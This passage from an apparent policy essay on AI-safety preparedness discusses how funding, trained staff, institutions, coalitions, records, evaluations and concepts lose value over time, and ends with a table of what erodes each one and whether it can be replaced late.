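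Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3 per cent of their money each year, should spend between 5 and 35 per cent. In their model, if making AGI safe was moderately difficult, the best rate over the rest of the decade was about 30 per cent a year for a median arrival date of 2030, 12 per cent for 2040 and 10 per cent for 2050. They think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research that other people do. It also has no good way to represent AI doing most of the research later, so it probably overstates the value of paying for research that AI could repeat.

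Money was the least durable item in Cook and Corlouer's model, and much of it was lost sooner than any of the research could have gone out of date. They assumed that money would at first grow by 20 per cent a year, starting from $32.3 billion in fortunes connected with effective altruism, the movement that supplied most of the funding. More than half of this, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and it was gone when his company FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

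A funder can guard against such a loss by not depending on one donor. Money can also still be valuable late. In the model, a funder who gets a clear warning and can spend a tenth of the money in the last six months does 36 per cent better than one who gets no warning. This gain requires something worth buying at the end, such as computing time for safety research, and someone trained to choose it.

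### People, institutions and records

Like the vaccine researchers, trained people can apply old skills to a new problem. But they also leave, retire and fall out of practice, and some of their skills become outdated along with the systems they concern. AI may later be able to replace much of their knowledge, but it is less likely to replace a minister's trust in an adviser of ten years or an inspector's legal authority.

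Institutions that look sound can still fail. In October 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first among 195 countries and Britain second. Both later had higher COVID-19 death rates than many lower-ranked countries. The index measured laws, laboratories and plans, but it could not measure whether leaders would use them well. Regular exercises are one way to test this, and they keep staff in practice. Setting up an institution late is slow for the same reasons that treaties are slow, though a government can sometimes give new duties to an existing agency.

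Coalitions may lose value as fast as influence over companies does, for the same reasons, and they are much harder to replace once there is a likely winner. Founders can slow this loss by writing rules for admitting new members. An agreement open to any company that trains a sufficiently large model would have survived the arrival of xAI better than one that named its members in 2022, though xAI would still have had to agree to join.

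Data and software tools need documentation and updates, and engineers can often rebuild a tool within weeks. Some records, however, are impossible to collect later. Physicists used to salvage steel from ships built before 1945 for sensitive instruments, because steel made later contained traces of fallout from nuclear tests. Researchers may also want to know how officials, teachers or judges made decisions before AI advised them, and they can gather that evidence only while enough people still work without AI.

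General concepts need the least upkeep. *The first type of transformative AI?* still uses Ord's idea of nearsightedness 11 years after he described it, and nobody had to maintain it. But concepts can be wrong, or divert attention from better ones. AI may eventually produce many better ones, though people would need time to absorb them.

| Preparation | What erodes it | Upkeep it needs | Can people replace it late? |
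|---|---|---|---|
| Research tied to one AI design | New designs | Repeating it on each new model | Usually, with AI help |
| Evaluations | Better models, leaked answers | New problems every year or two | Yes, if a skilled team exists |
| Numerical thresholds in law | Growing computing power, ways round the measure | Regular revision | The number quickly, the measure slowly |
| Detailed plans | Changes in who governs and how | Redrafting and exercises | The text yes, the practice no |
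| Data and tools | Changing systems and formats | Documentation and updates | Tools yes, records of the past no |
| Physical stocks | Expiry, use without replacement | Rotation | Mainly by countries with factories |
| Factories and other plant | Wear, loss of skilled staff | Regular production | Slowly |
| Trained people | Departures, outdated skills | Pay and practice | Their knowledge partly, their standing hardly |
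| Institutions | Budget cuts, neglect by leaders | Funds, staff and exercises | Slowly |
| Coalitions | New competitors, diverging interests | Regular contact, rules for newcomers | Rarely, once a winner is likely |
| General concepts | Better theories | Very little | Perhaps, but people need time to absorb them |
| Money | Bad investments, dependence on one donor | Spreading the risk | Often, if the cause has become popular |

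These are judgements about typical cases, and a single project can belong in several rows. A laboratory that tests AI models has a building, a staff, a set of tests and perhaps a legal mandate. Its tests may be useless in 18 months, but its staff could be useful for a decade if they are still paid. If a funder pays only for the first set of tests, those tests will be obsolete by the time the laboratory becomes good at its job.
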